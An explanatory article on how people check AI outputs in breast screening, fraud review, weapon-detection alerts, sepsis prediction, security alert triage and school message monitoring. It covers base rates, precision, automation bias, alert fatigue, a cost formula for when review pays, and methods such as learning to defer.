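# Human verification of AI outputs in diagnosis, fraud detection and threat alerting

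## What does it mean for a person to check an AI's output?

Human verification of AI outputs means that a person examines what an AI system has produced, usually a score, label or alert, and can change what happens next. Hospitals, banks, online shops, benefit agencies and schools use versions of it. An arrangement has a "human in the loop" if a person must review or confirm the output before it takes effect. The reviewer is the person who does the checking, such as a radiologist, fraud analyst or school safety officer.

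At Johns Hopkins, ten breast radiologists read screening mammograms with the help of a commercial tool called Transpara, as described in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026). The tool gives the whole examination a risk score from 1 to 98, which the vendor's cut-offs turn into "low", "intermediate" or "elevated". It also places up to two marks on each image, a diamond for calcifications and a circle for soft-tissue findings. The radiologist looks at the same images and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests, without having to follow the score.

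*Review payments*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, lists the information an analyst has when checking a held card payment: the risk level, the factors that most affected the score, and other payments from the same customer, internet address or card. If the shop has authorised the payment but not yet collected the money, the analyst can collect it or cancel the payment. Stripe's *Review uncaptured payments* warns that approving the review does not collect the money, which takes a second click.

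ZeroEyes makes software that searches camera footage for firearms. When the software detects a possible gun, it shows an operator a still image with a green box around the object. The operator enlarges the image and either presses "dispatch" or marks a false positive, all within seconds. Tyndall Air Force Base says the software sends an alert for anything that even remotely resembles a gun, and that tools and equipment can trigger it.

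### Four arrangements

These jobs differ in what the reviewer sees, which limits the mistakes the reviewer can correct. EDPS (2026), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, says more generally that the effectiveness of oversight "depends significantly on how it is designed". Four designs cover most cases.

In the Johns Hopkins clinic, the AI advises the radiologist, who makes the decision. The radiologist reads every examination, including those with low scores, so the tool does not reduce the number of examinations a person has to read. The radiologist can disagree with the tool in either direction, by recalling a woman it scored as low risk or by not recalling one it scored as elevated risk.

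Online shops more often let the AI sort the cases and have people review some of them. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) worked with a large merchant whose model scored each payment from 0 to 1,000. The system approved every payment that scored under 500 (82.1% of payments) and declined every payment above 617 (3.2%). Scores from 500 to 617 form the review band, and the rule that sends those payments to a person is called a deferral. Analysts can allow the payment, reject it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer. No one reviews a fraudulent payment that scores 450 unless one of the merchant's own rules selects it for review.

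An AI can also sort cases while a person still reads every one. In the Swedish MASAI trial of 106,000 women, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Gun detection uses a different design, in which the AI raises alerts and a person confirms or cancels them. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) describes a system called Omnilert running on more than 7,000 school cameras. Trained safety staff review each alert and notify the police if they validate it. If they cancel it, nothing further is supposed to happen. These reviewers can remove false alarms, but they can't catch a gun the software missed, because they only review alerts. Whether cancelling an alert stops the response also depends on who else received it. At Kenwood High School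 on October 20, 2025, staff cancelled an alert within two minutes. Principals and other staff also receive alerts "for awareness", and eleven minutes after the cancellation, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer. Police arrived six minutes later.

Finally, the AI can act by itself while a person keeps the ability to intervene. By default, Stripe blocks payments it rates as high-risk. A merchant who knows a blocked customer is honest can add their card or email address to an allow list. This does not retry the blocked payment, according to *Stripe risk evaluations of payment methods*, a help page from Hint, a software firm that uses Stripe. No human is in the loop here, because the block takes effect before anyone checks it, and a person can intervene only after noticing it.

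These designs are not always distinct, because the same review queue can be a check before or after the fact, depending on when the shop collects its money. Stripe allows payments of "elevated" risk by default and, on some plans, puts them in a review queue. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* gives the example of a payment with a score of 68. Most payments in that queue have already gone through, so the analyst can only refund them. If the shop collects later, the screen adds a "capture" button and replaces "refund" with "cancel".

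A single system can also combine designs. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study that followed radiologists in Germany's national screening programme. The radiologists used a system that tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal". It also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared only after a radiologist had judged an examination to be clear when the system had rated it highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious region, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. Making people commit to their own answer first is an example of cognitive forcing, a term for procedures that make people think before they accept advice.

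### The four outcomes and the threshold

A yes-or-no decision has four possible outcomes. The table shows how many of the 24,427 mammograms in the Johns Hopkins study had each one. The counts combine the study's patient groups and treat an "elevated" score as a yes from the AI. "No cancer" means no cancer diagnosis followed within a year.

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI score elevated | 98 (true positives) | 824 (false positives) |
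| AI score lower | 107 (false negatives) | 23,398 (true negatives) |

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the system detects, here 98 of 205 cancers, or 48%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, here 23,398 of 24,222, or 96.6%. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are correct, here 98 of 922, or 10.6%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are positive, here 205 of 24,427, or 0.84%.

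Reviewers experience a tool's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Nine out of ten women with an elevated score had no cancer, even though the tool was right about nearly all healthy women, because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer. Base rates also depend on which cases are counted. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment, 15% of the payments were fraudulent because they came from the review band, after the model had already removed the easy cases.

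All these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert or takes an action. If the Johns Hopkins clinic also counted "intermediate" scores as a yes, the threshold would drop from 75 to 43. The AI's missed cancers would fall from 107 to 17, and its false alarms would rise from 824 to 9,255.

Norwegian data show the trade-off in smaller steps. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran Transpara on 117,709 old examinations. Radiologists had found 737 cancers on these examinations, and another 200 came to light within two years. In this study, Transpara's output runs from 1 to 10. The counts below are for the newer of the two software versions tested.

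| Scores that raise an alert | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | 778 | 159 | 11,827 |
| 9 and 10 | 833 | 104 | 23,318 |
| 8 to 10 | 860 | 77 | 36,366 |

Lowering the threshold from 10 to 9 finds 55 more cancers, with about 209 extra false alarms for each one. The next step down finds 27 more, with about 483 for each. Where to stop depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and the harms are rarely equal. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, a merchant who lets a fraud through loses the goods and pays a surcharge, while one who blocks an honest customer risks losing the sale and perhaps the customer's later business.

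In the Norwegian data, about one in sixteen examinations that scored 10 out of 10 involved cancer, although that score sounds close to certain. The scale is a ranking, which the vendor sets so that roughly a tenth of examinations fall on each number, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. Anomaly scores, common in fraud and security work, need similar care because they measure how unusual a case is compared with past data, and a large order from a new country can be very unusual but legitimate.

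Calibration means that stated confidence matches observed frequency, so outputs given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It can fail for some groups and not for others. Transpara's vendor expected 167 cancers per 1,000 examinations labelled "elevated". Among examinations with that label, Ambinder and colleagues found 136 per 1,000 for women with no previous breast procedure, but only about 49 for women who had had breast surgery or carried a biopsy clip, a small metal marker.

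### What the reviewer corrects and what the reviewer spoils

The counts so far describe only the AI. To judge the reviewer's check, we compare the AI's output with the decision after review. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. At Johns Hopkins, 17 women with cancer had low AI scores, and the radiologists recalled 9 of them anyway, a catch rate of 53% for this kind of error.

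Conversely, in a wrong override the reviewer changes a correct output into an incorrect one. The radiologists failed to recall 3 of the 175 cancers that the tool had marked in the right place. They missed another 7 cancers where the examination had an intermediate or elevated score but the mark was on a different part of the breast. Whether those 7 are wrong overrides depends on whether the score or the mark counts as the output.

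Catches usually come with wrong overrides, and in the German figures the wrong overrides far outnumber the catches. Among women in the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers. That makes 20 catches and 1,885 wrong overrides, or about 94 unnecessary recalls for each cancer that the software had passed as normal. (In more than half of the group, only one of the two radiologists was using the AI viewer, so some of these recalls began with doctors who never saw the tag.) A screening programme may well accept that ratio, but a shop probably would not turn away 94 good customers to stop one fraud.

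Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. One mistake it can cause is a commission error, which means acting on a wrong output. The German safety net appeared in 2,233 examinations and radiologists accepted it in 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The other 337 women were recalled unnecessarily, after a radiologist had at first correctly judged their images clear. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012 to measure automation bias by changes of this kind, from a right first judgement to a wrong one under the system's influence.

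Still, a commission error does not prove that the person who made it was biased. Nearly one in five accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about 6 in 1,000 for all women screened. A radiologist who takes such an alert seriously is relying on it about as much as its accuracy justifies, and will sometimes be wrong.

An omission error occurs when a reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The most likely examples at Johns Hopkins are the 8 cancers that the AI scored low and the radiologists also cleared. But radiologists miss cancers without any AI, and some tumours hardly show on a mammogram, so only a comparison with people who did not see the score could show how many of the 8 were missed partly because of it. A separate, large experimental literature examines why capable reviewers defer to wrong outputs.

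### Where the worry comes from

Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation*, a classic paper about chemical plants and flight decks, that designers automate what they can and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks". One of these tasks is monitoring the automation, which people do badly. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

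Bainbridge's more serious objection was logical. A company installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is deciding well, which she called "an impossible task". The operator's skill also fades from lack of use, even though rare emergencies require more skill than the ordinary work did. There is some modern evidence that skill fades in this way. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics introduced an AI aid and in 22.4% afterwards. Changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain part of the drop.

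Bainbridge's argument applies best where the AI acts and a person's only role is to step in if needed. It applies less well to a radiologist who reads each image, because the radiologist is doing the task rather than monitoring a machine. The gun-detection operator has an automatic alarm, which Bainbridge recommended for rare events, but someone must still notice when the alarm stops working.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

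Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse of automation largely to false alarms, and the false alarms to designers who set the alert threshold without considering the base rate. Companies that sell a human check can have a reason to set the threshold low. ZeroEyes puts detection ahead of reducing false positives because, it says, its "expert analysts filter false positives". This is sensible as long as the analysts keep examining each image properly, but Parasuraman and Riley expected a long run of false alarms to wear down such attention.

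## How often are alerts false, and how does that affect the people who check them?

When a problem is rare, most alerts about it are false, even if the system that raises them is accurate. The base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate together determine what share of alerts are false. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags (100% minus the specificity).

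A public dataset of credit card payments, used in *Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate*, contains 284,807 transactions, of which 492 are fraudulent. The base rate is therefore 0.17%. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. It catches 443 of the 492 frauds. It also flags 1% of the 284,315 honest payments, which is 2,843. An analyst who works through all 3,286 alerts will find that about 13% are real. The general formula is:

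precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The second term in the denominator is the false alerts, and it dominates whenever harmless cases vastly outnumber harmful ones. This is why a better false-positive rate helps so much more than better sensitivity:

| Detector | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 1% false-positive rate | 443 | 2,843 | 13.5% |
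| 100% sensitivity, 1% false-positive rate | 492 | 2,843 | 14.8% |
| 90% sensitivity, 0.1% false-positive rate | 443 | 284 | 60.9% |

This dataset has 578 honest payments for each fraudulent one. For half of a detector's alerts to be real, its sensitivity must be 578 times its false-positive rate, so a detector that catches 90% of the fraud can flag only about one in 640 honest payments.

Real models do about as well as the first row. *Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate* trained four models with the false positive rate capped at 1%. They caught 79% to 83% of the fraud, but even for the most precise model, only 19% of the payments it flagged were fraudulent. Only about 40 of the 100 payments that each model scored highest were fraudulent.

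Computer security researchers know this as the base-rate argument, from Axelsson's 1999 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a network that logs a million records a day, of which about 20 come from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alerts to be real, a detector that caught all of them could flag only one in every 100,000 harmless records. He concluded that the false alarm rate, rather than the ability to recognise attacks, limits what intrusion detection can do. The journal version, Axelsson (2000), adds a medical example. If a patient tests positive for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and the test is 99% accurate, the patient's chance of being ill is still only about 1%.

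Cameras that look for guns in schools are an extreme case, because guns there are so rare. If 7,000 cameras, roughly the number in Baltimore County's schools, each raised one false alert every 1,000 days, they would together produce about 2,500 false alerts a year, for perhaps one real gun. That false-alert rate is hypothetical, not a measurement of any product, and it would be impressively low. Seven alerts a day is a light workload, but a reviewer could work for years and see only false alerts, set off by objects such as umbrellas and phones.

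### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes health record software, released a model that warns staff which patients may develop sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on patients Epic had not used. At the usual alert threshold, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

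Epic had reported better results. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins, based on billing codes, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Timing matters because an alert that arrives after doctors have acted is of little use. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* that the median alert in two Houston emergency departments gave no advance warning.

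These figures describe a model that Epic has since replaced, although more than 100 health care organisations were still using it in August 2025. The second version came out in 2022 and runs in 731 hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Each system had first tuned the model on its own past patients. To compare the systems, the researchers chose the threshold at each site that detected 60% of sepsis cases.

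| Health system | Visits with sepsis | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% |

The new model is better than the old one, whose precision at the same sensitivity was between 7% and 14%. The table also shows how the base rate affects precision. MetroHealth had a third of Oregon's false-positive rate, yet a smaller share of its alerts were real, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. A hospital therefore can't assume it will get the same precision as another hospital.

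This table counts each visit once, so it understates how many false alerts staff receive. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and the same patient can set off many alerts. Wong and colleagues counted individual scores above the threshold and found that staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 of them for each one that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of counting at three Boston-area hospitals, using a version of the model that had not been tuned to local patients. They found 6 false alerts for each true one when they counted patients, and 24 when they counted predictions.

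One way to save reviewers' attention is to mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though precision stayed low. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting made the model worse at separating patients who will develop sepsis from those who won't. Its score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They think this is probably because patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off a false alert early, and the mute then silences the alert that would have been useful, which creates an omission error.

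### Security operations centres

Analysts in a security operations centre watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack. They close most alerts and pass a few on for investigation. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, studied the nine-person centre at a supercomputing institute in Illinois. Its network monitoring produced 115.6 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, with between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. About one in 10,000 was connected to a successful attack.

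Not all the others were false. At least 27% came from real attacks that failed. Another 49% were what security analysts call benign triggers, where the system correctly detects the activity it was built to detect, but that activity is legitimate. Nobody could have read all the alerts, and from 2020 a router at the centre handled some by automatically blocking the source. Despite their volume, network alerts could not detect 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

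Analysts draw the same distinction. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. The figure in the title is one analyst's estimate of the share of false alarms among those his team has to check. Most of the false alarms turned out to be benign triggers. For example, one company sold a folding table whose product name contained "drop table", which is also a command for deleting part of a database. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, and the analysts couldn't switch the rule off because it might one day catch a real attack.

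Deciding that an alarm is benign therefore takes knowledge of the organisation, which the alarm seldom contains. Analysts who work for outside clients often lack that knowledge. Some told Alahmadi and colleagues that they pass on too many alarms because they fear appearing incompetent or incurring fines if they miss something. Their clients then have to deal with the false alarms.

One way to reduce false alerts is to narrow the rules that trigger them. An exception for the furniture company would save its analysts a good deal of time, but would also hide a real attack that looked like the excluded activity. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), such exceptions accumulate in collections of detection rules and tend to stay there.

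Another response is to have an AI do the first round of checking. The security firm Sophos built a system that learns from its analysts' past decisions and closes alerts they would probably dismiss. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) reports that the system handled about 3.1 million alerts over six months in Sophos's own centre and reduced the number analysts saw by 61%, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%. In the historical data, analysts had judged 13% of alerts worth investigating. If that share also held for incoming alerts in live use, about 34% of the alerts left in the queue would have been worth investigating, a large improvement for reviewers. But because the system is trained to reproduce analysts' past decisions, it would also learn to dismiss any type of attack they had routinely dismissed.

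Language models can also investigate alerts by searching the logs. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to an attack, and tried five common ways of organising the investigation. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, which dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts under each method. It often took an empty search result as a sign that nothing was wrong. Asking the model to review its own answer made the results worse. With one method, it corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

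The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. Closing an alert requires stronger evidence than sending it to an analyst. The system missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts and sent analysts about 230 alerts, about 12 of which were unrelated to the attack. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5 9B, did nearly as well in the same arrangement.

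Few of those 230 alerts were false, partly because attacks made up 18% of the test. If the same error rates held at a centre where one alert in 10,000 was real, fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached an analyst would be real. This comparison is rough because the test also counts scans for weaknesses as attacks, and Yang and colleagues would put many of those among the failed attempts. Results from a test set with many attacks are a poor guide to a system's precision in use until someone recalculates them for the place where it will work.

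### Pupils' messages

Many US schools use software that scans what students write on school accounts for signs of violence or self-harm. For an Associated Press investigation published in August 2025, Sharon Lurye obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas. A system called Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 came from homework. Photography students had to see the principal because the software had flagged their pictures as nudity and removed the files from their accounts. Students who had kept copies could show that this was a mistake. The district later changed the settings to reduce false alerts.

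A precision of more than a third is high compared with that of sepsis alerts. Gaggle says its own staff review flagged material before alerting the school, which may be part of the reason. No one can tell from the records how many pupils in danger the software missed, so its sensitivity is unknown.

False alerts also do more harm here than in a security centre, where the analyst closes the alert and nobody else notices. The same investigation describes a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whom police arrested over a violent joke she had written to friends. The software had correctly detected threatening words, much as the security rule had detected "drop table". Whether the words were a threat depended on the conversation around them, and the adults who received the alert had to judge that.

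### What rarity does to the reviewer

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

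People may miss some rare targets out of haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared in a similar task when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that they had got used to pressing "no" and noticed the target a moment too late. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) let people correct themselves in a harder search, through X-ray images of luggage, people still missed many rare targets.

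The best evidence from professionals at work comes from a breast screening study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 examinations with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 examinations in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. They also knew that this session was part of a study, which could account for some of the improvement.

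In an earlier laboratory study, Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the share of abnormal chest images from 2% to 28% and found no significant difference in how accurately readers told normal from abnormal. The two results are compatible because Gur and colleagues measured how well readers could rank images from least to most suspicious. A reader can rank images equally well whether disease is rare or common, and still demand stronger evidence before calling for more tests when it is rare.

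The prevalence effect depends on how rare real cases are among the AI outputs a person checks. A fraud analyst whose review band is 15% fraudulent sees plenty of real cases, even though fraud is very rare among all payments, so the AI should weaken the effect. The effect should be strong for the reviewer of camera alerts in the hypothetical above, because only one alert in 2,500 shows a gun. It should also be strong for a radiologist who reads the examinations an AI has labelled low risk, because the AI has already removed most of the cancers. No study described here tested these predictions directly.

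False alarms also make people less likely to respond. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms of varying reliability. Most students responded about as often as the alarms were true, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to roughly a quarter of them. This is a poor strategy when missing a true alarm has serious consequences.

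Bonafide and colleagues (2015) found evidence of this alert fatigue in hospitals too. They filmed nurses at a children's hospital, where 99% of the monitor alarms on the ordinary ward needed no action. The more such alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. The study was observational, so nurses with more alarms may have responded more slowly because they were busier.

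Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 warnings to air traffic controllers that two aircraft were getting too close, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored more warnings, but there was no sign that they ignored the true ones or responded more slowly. They had often begun to redirect an aircraft before the warning sounded. Being able to see the traffic for themselves probably protected them from the effects of false warnings. A nurse in the corridor has only the sound to go on, and a security analyst may have little more than a line of text.

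In security, there is a well-known incident but little measurement of how false alarms affect responses to real attacks. In 2013 a new detection tool at the retailer Target recognised the malware that thieves were using to steal customers' card data. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the tool, and note that staff had switched off its ability to delete malicious files automatically. Many centres do this because they don't trust alarms enough to let them interrupt the business. One incident can't show that false alarms caused the failure. Analysts describe burnout and desensitisation in the interviews, but the interviews don't measure how many attacks they miss as a result.

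The third effect is the decline of vigilance, which Bainbridge took from laboratory experiments. It has been hard to find in breast screening. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial with more than a million women at 46 English centres, where two people read each woman's mammograms. In half of the batches, the second reader went through the examinations in the opposite order, so that the two would not both be tired for the same woman. Readers found no more cancers this way than when both used the same order. Screening readers work through short batches and make a decision about every image. People in vigilance experiments watch a display and wait, which is much closer to what a guard does when waiting for a camera alert.

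## When is a human check worth having?

A human check prevents some errors, introduces others and takes time. For a given AI output, it is worth having when

p × c × L > (1 − p) × w × M + k

The left side is the average loss the check prevents. The right side is the average loss from the reviewer's own mistakes, plus the cost of the check.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the AI's output is wrong | 5% or 30% |
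| c | Catch rate: chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong output | 40% |
| L | Loss that a correction avoids | 1,000 |
| w | Wrong-override rate: chance that the reviewer spoils a correct output | 3% |
| M | Loss from a wrong override | 1,000 |
| k | Cost of the check, including delay | 5 |

Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time. The check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.40 × 1,000 = 20 per case. Wrong overrides add an average loss of 0.95 × 0.03 × 1,000 = 28.5, and the review itself adds 5, for a total of 33.5. The check does more harm than good, even though the reviewer catches 40% of the errors and spoils only 3% of the correct outputs, because there are 19 correct outputs for each wrong one.

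If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, the same reviewer prevents a loss of 120 and costs 26. The check breaks even when the AI is wrong about 8% of the time.

In the formula, p is the chance of error for the kind of case under review, which can be far from the AI's overall error rate. For example, an AI might be wrong on 1% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones. If one case in seven is hard, its overall error rate is about 5%. Checking every case would then lose money, but checking only the hard ones would gain 94 per case checked.

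L and M depend on what the AI decided. Suppose a shop loses 500 when it accepts a fraudulent payment and 50 when it turns away an honest customer. If the AI approves a payment, a correct override saves 500 and a wrong one costs 50. With the same reviewer, checking approvals pays even if only 5% of them are wrong (a gain of 10 against a cost of 6.4). If the AI blocks a payment, a correct override saves only 50 and a wrong one costs 500, so a check does not pay even if 40% of the blocks are wrong (a gain of 8 against a cost of 14). The shop therefore needs to do the calculation separately for each kind of output.

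The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a check's results what values would justify it. Reading the examinations that the German screening software had tagged as normal was worthwhile if finding one cancer outweighed 94 unnecessary recalls and the work of reading about 7,700 examinations.

### What makes a check more or less valuable

A check is worth more when the AI's error would be hard to undo. If the system wrongly blocks a customer's card but the customer can pay another way, catching the error in advance saves little. In the example with p at 30%, reducing L from 1,000 to 100 cuts the gain from 120 to 12, which is less than the cost of 26. L is also small when the check comes too late. An analyst who spots a fraud after the goods have left the warehouse can refund the cardholder but can't get the goods back.

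Wrong overrides also do less harm when they can be reversed. If a radiologist recalls a healthy woman for more tests, she suffers anxiety and loses time, but the tests usually show that she is healthy before anyone treats her for cancer. This is partly why a screening programme can tolerate so many wrong overrides for each catch.

The time available matters because delay is part of k. Holding a parcel for an hour does little harm, but an hour's delay in treating sepsis can be dangerous. A hurried reviewer will probably also have a lower catch rate. When waiting is dangerous, an organisation can sometimes take a step that is easy to reverse and have a person check it straight afterwards. For example, a bank can freeze a transfer before an analyst decides whether to cancel it.

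Reviewers can only handle so many cases, so checking one means leaving another unchecked. Their time is best spent on the cases where a check has the highest expected gain, which are not necessarily those most likely to be wrong. If reviewers catch 40% of the missed frauds they check, checking a payment of 50 with a 50% chance of being a missed fraud prevents an average loss of 10, while checking a payment of 2,000 with a 10% chance prevents an average loss of 80. Medical programmes can prioritise checks in a similar way. The Swedish screening trial, for example, used the AI's score to decide which examinations a second radiologist would read.

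The catch rate depends heavily on whether the person and the machine make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI and a radiologist, each working alone, both miss 100 of the same 500 tumours. If their mistakes are unrelated, the radiologist will find about 80 of the 100 tumours that the AI missed. If both tend to miss the tumours that barely show on the image, they might share 80 misses, and the radiologist would then find only 20. The radiologist is equally skilled in both cases, but the catch rate falls from 80% to 20%. Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed this kind of arrangement mathematically. In Gan and Gan's description of that analysis, a human and an automated monitor observe partially correlated channels.

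A reviewer's accuracy when working alone is therefore a poor guide to the value of the check. A check is worth having where the AI is likely to be wrong and the reviewer has information or skill that it lacks. For example, a security analyst who knows that the company sells drop-leaf tables can dismiss an alarm that the detector cannot recognise as harmless.

### Letting the AI hand over uncertain cases

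The AI's own confidence is the simplest guide to where it is likely to be wrong. Chow (1970) worked out when a classifier should decline to answer, an approach now called the reject option. If each error carries a loss L and each refusal a fixed loss k, the classifier should refuse whenever p × L is greater than k, where p is the probability that its answer is wrong. Lowering the threshold for refusing reduces errors among the cases the classifier decides, but leaves more cases for someone else to decide.

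The formula above reduces to Chow's rule if the reviewer catches every error and never changes a correct output to a wrong one. With L at 1,000 and k at 5, the AI should then refer to the reviewer every case with more than a 0.5% chance of error. For the fallible reviewer in the example, the threshold was about 8%. An organisation that sets its review band as if its staff were infallible will send them many cases on which their checks do harm. The rule also relies on the AI's stated confidence being well calibrated, because p is taken from it.

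An AI's confidence alone doesn't show whether a person would do better. For example, the AI and a doctor might each have a 60% chance of reading a blurred image correctly, while on a clearer image the AI has an 85% chance and the doctor 97%. A rule based on the AI's confidence would send the doctor the blurred image, where the doctor is no more likely to be right. It would be better to send the clearer one, where the doctor is more accurate than the AI.

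Madras and colleagues (2018) proposed a method called learning to defer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes it as using two neural networks, one to make decisions and another to choose whether the AI or a person should decide each case. During training, the system is penalized for the AI's errors on cases it keeps and for the person's errors on cases it passes on. Each case passed on also adds a fixed penalty for using the person's time. Training reduces the total penalty, so the system learns to defer when the person's advantage over the AI outweighs that fixed penalty.

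Leitão and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud detection company Feedzai, describe several obstacles to using this method in practice. It needs a human decision on every training case, but fraud analysts review only a small share of payments, and those are the difficult ones. Because the two networks train together, the AI can also become poor at the cases it expects to hand over. It then can't give analysts useful advice on those cases or take over if the analysts are away. The method also picks the best decision-maker for each case separately, so an analyst who is better than everyone else at everything gets every case.

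Another difficulty is that some decisions prevent anyone from learning whether they were right. If a shop accepts a fraudulent payment, it will probably learn of its mistake when the cardholder complains, but if it declines a payment, it never finds out whether the payment was fraudulent. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Because of it, a shop can't directly count how many honest customers its AI blocked or its analysts turned away, so it can't fully measure p, c or w.

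There are partial solutions. If two analysts receive similar cases and decline the same share of them, the one who lets through less fraud is probably the better judge. A method by Gao and colleagues (2021) learns from money gained and lost instead of correct answers, and counts every declined payment as zero. A shop could also accept a small random sample of the payments it would normally decline and see which are fraudulent, though it would have to pay for the resulting fraud.

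### Sharing cases among a team of reviewers

Data on how individual fraud analysts decide are scarce, so researchers at Feedzai simulated the analysts. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) combines a million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, with the decisions of 50 simulated analysts. The analysts vary in accuracy, in how far they follow the AI's score, and in how unfairly they treat older applicants. Each can handle only a limited number of cases, and some are absent at times. The researchers compared ways of assigning cases under 300 combinations of these conditions.

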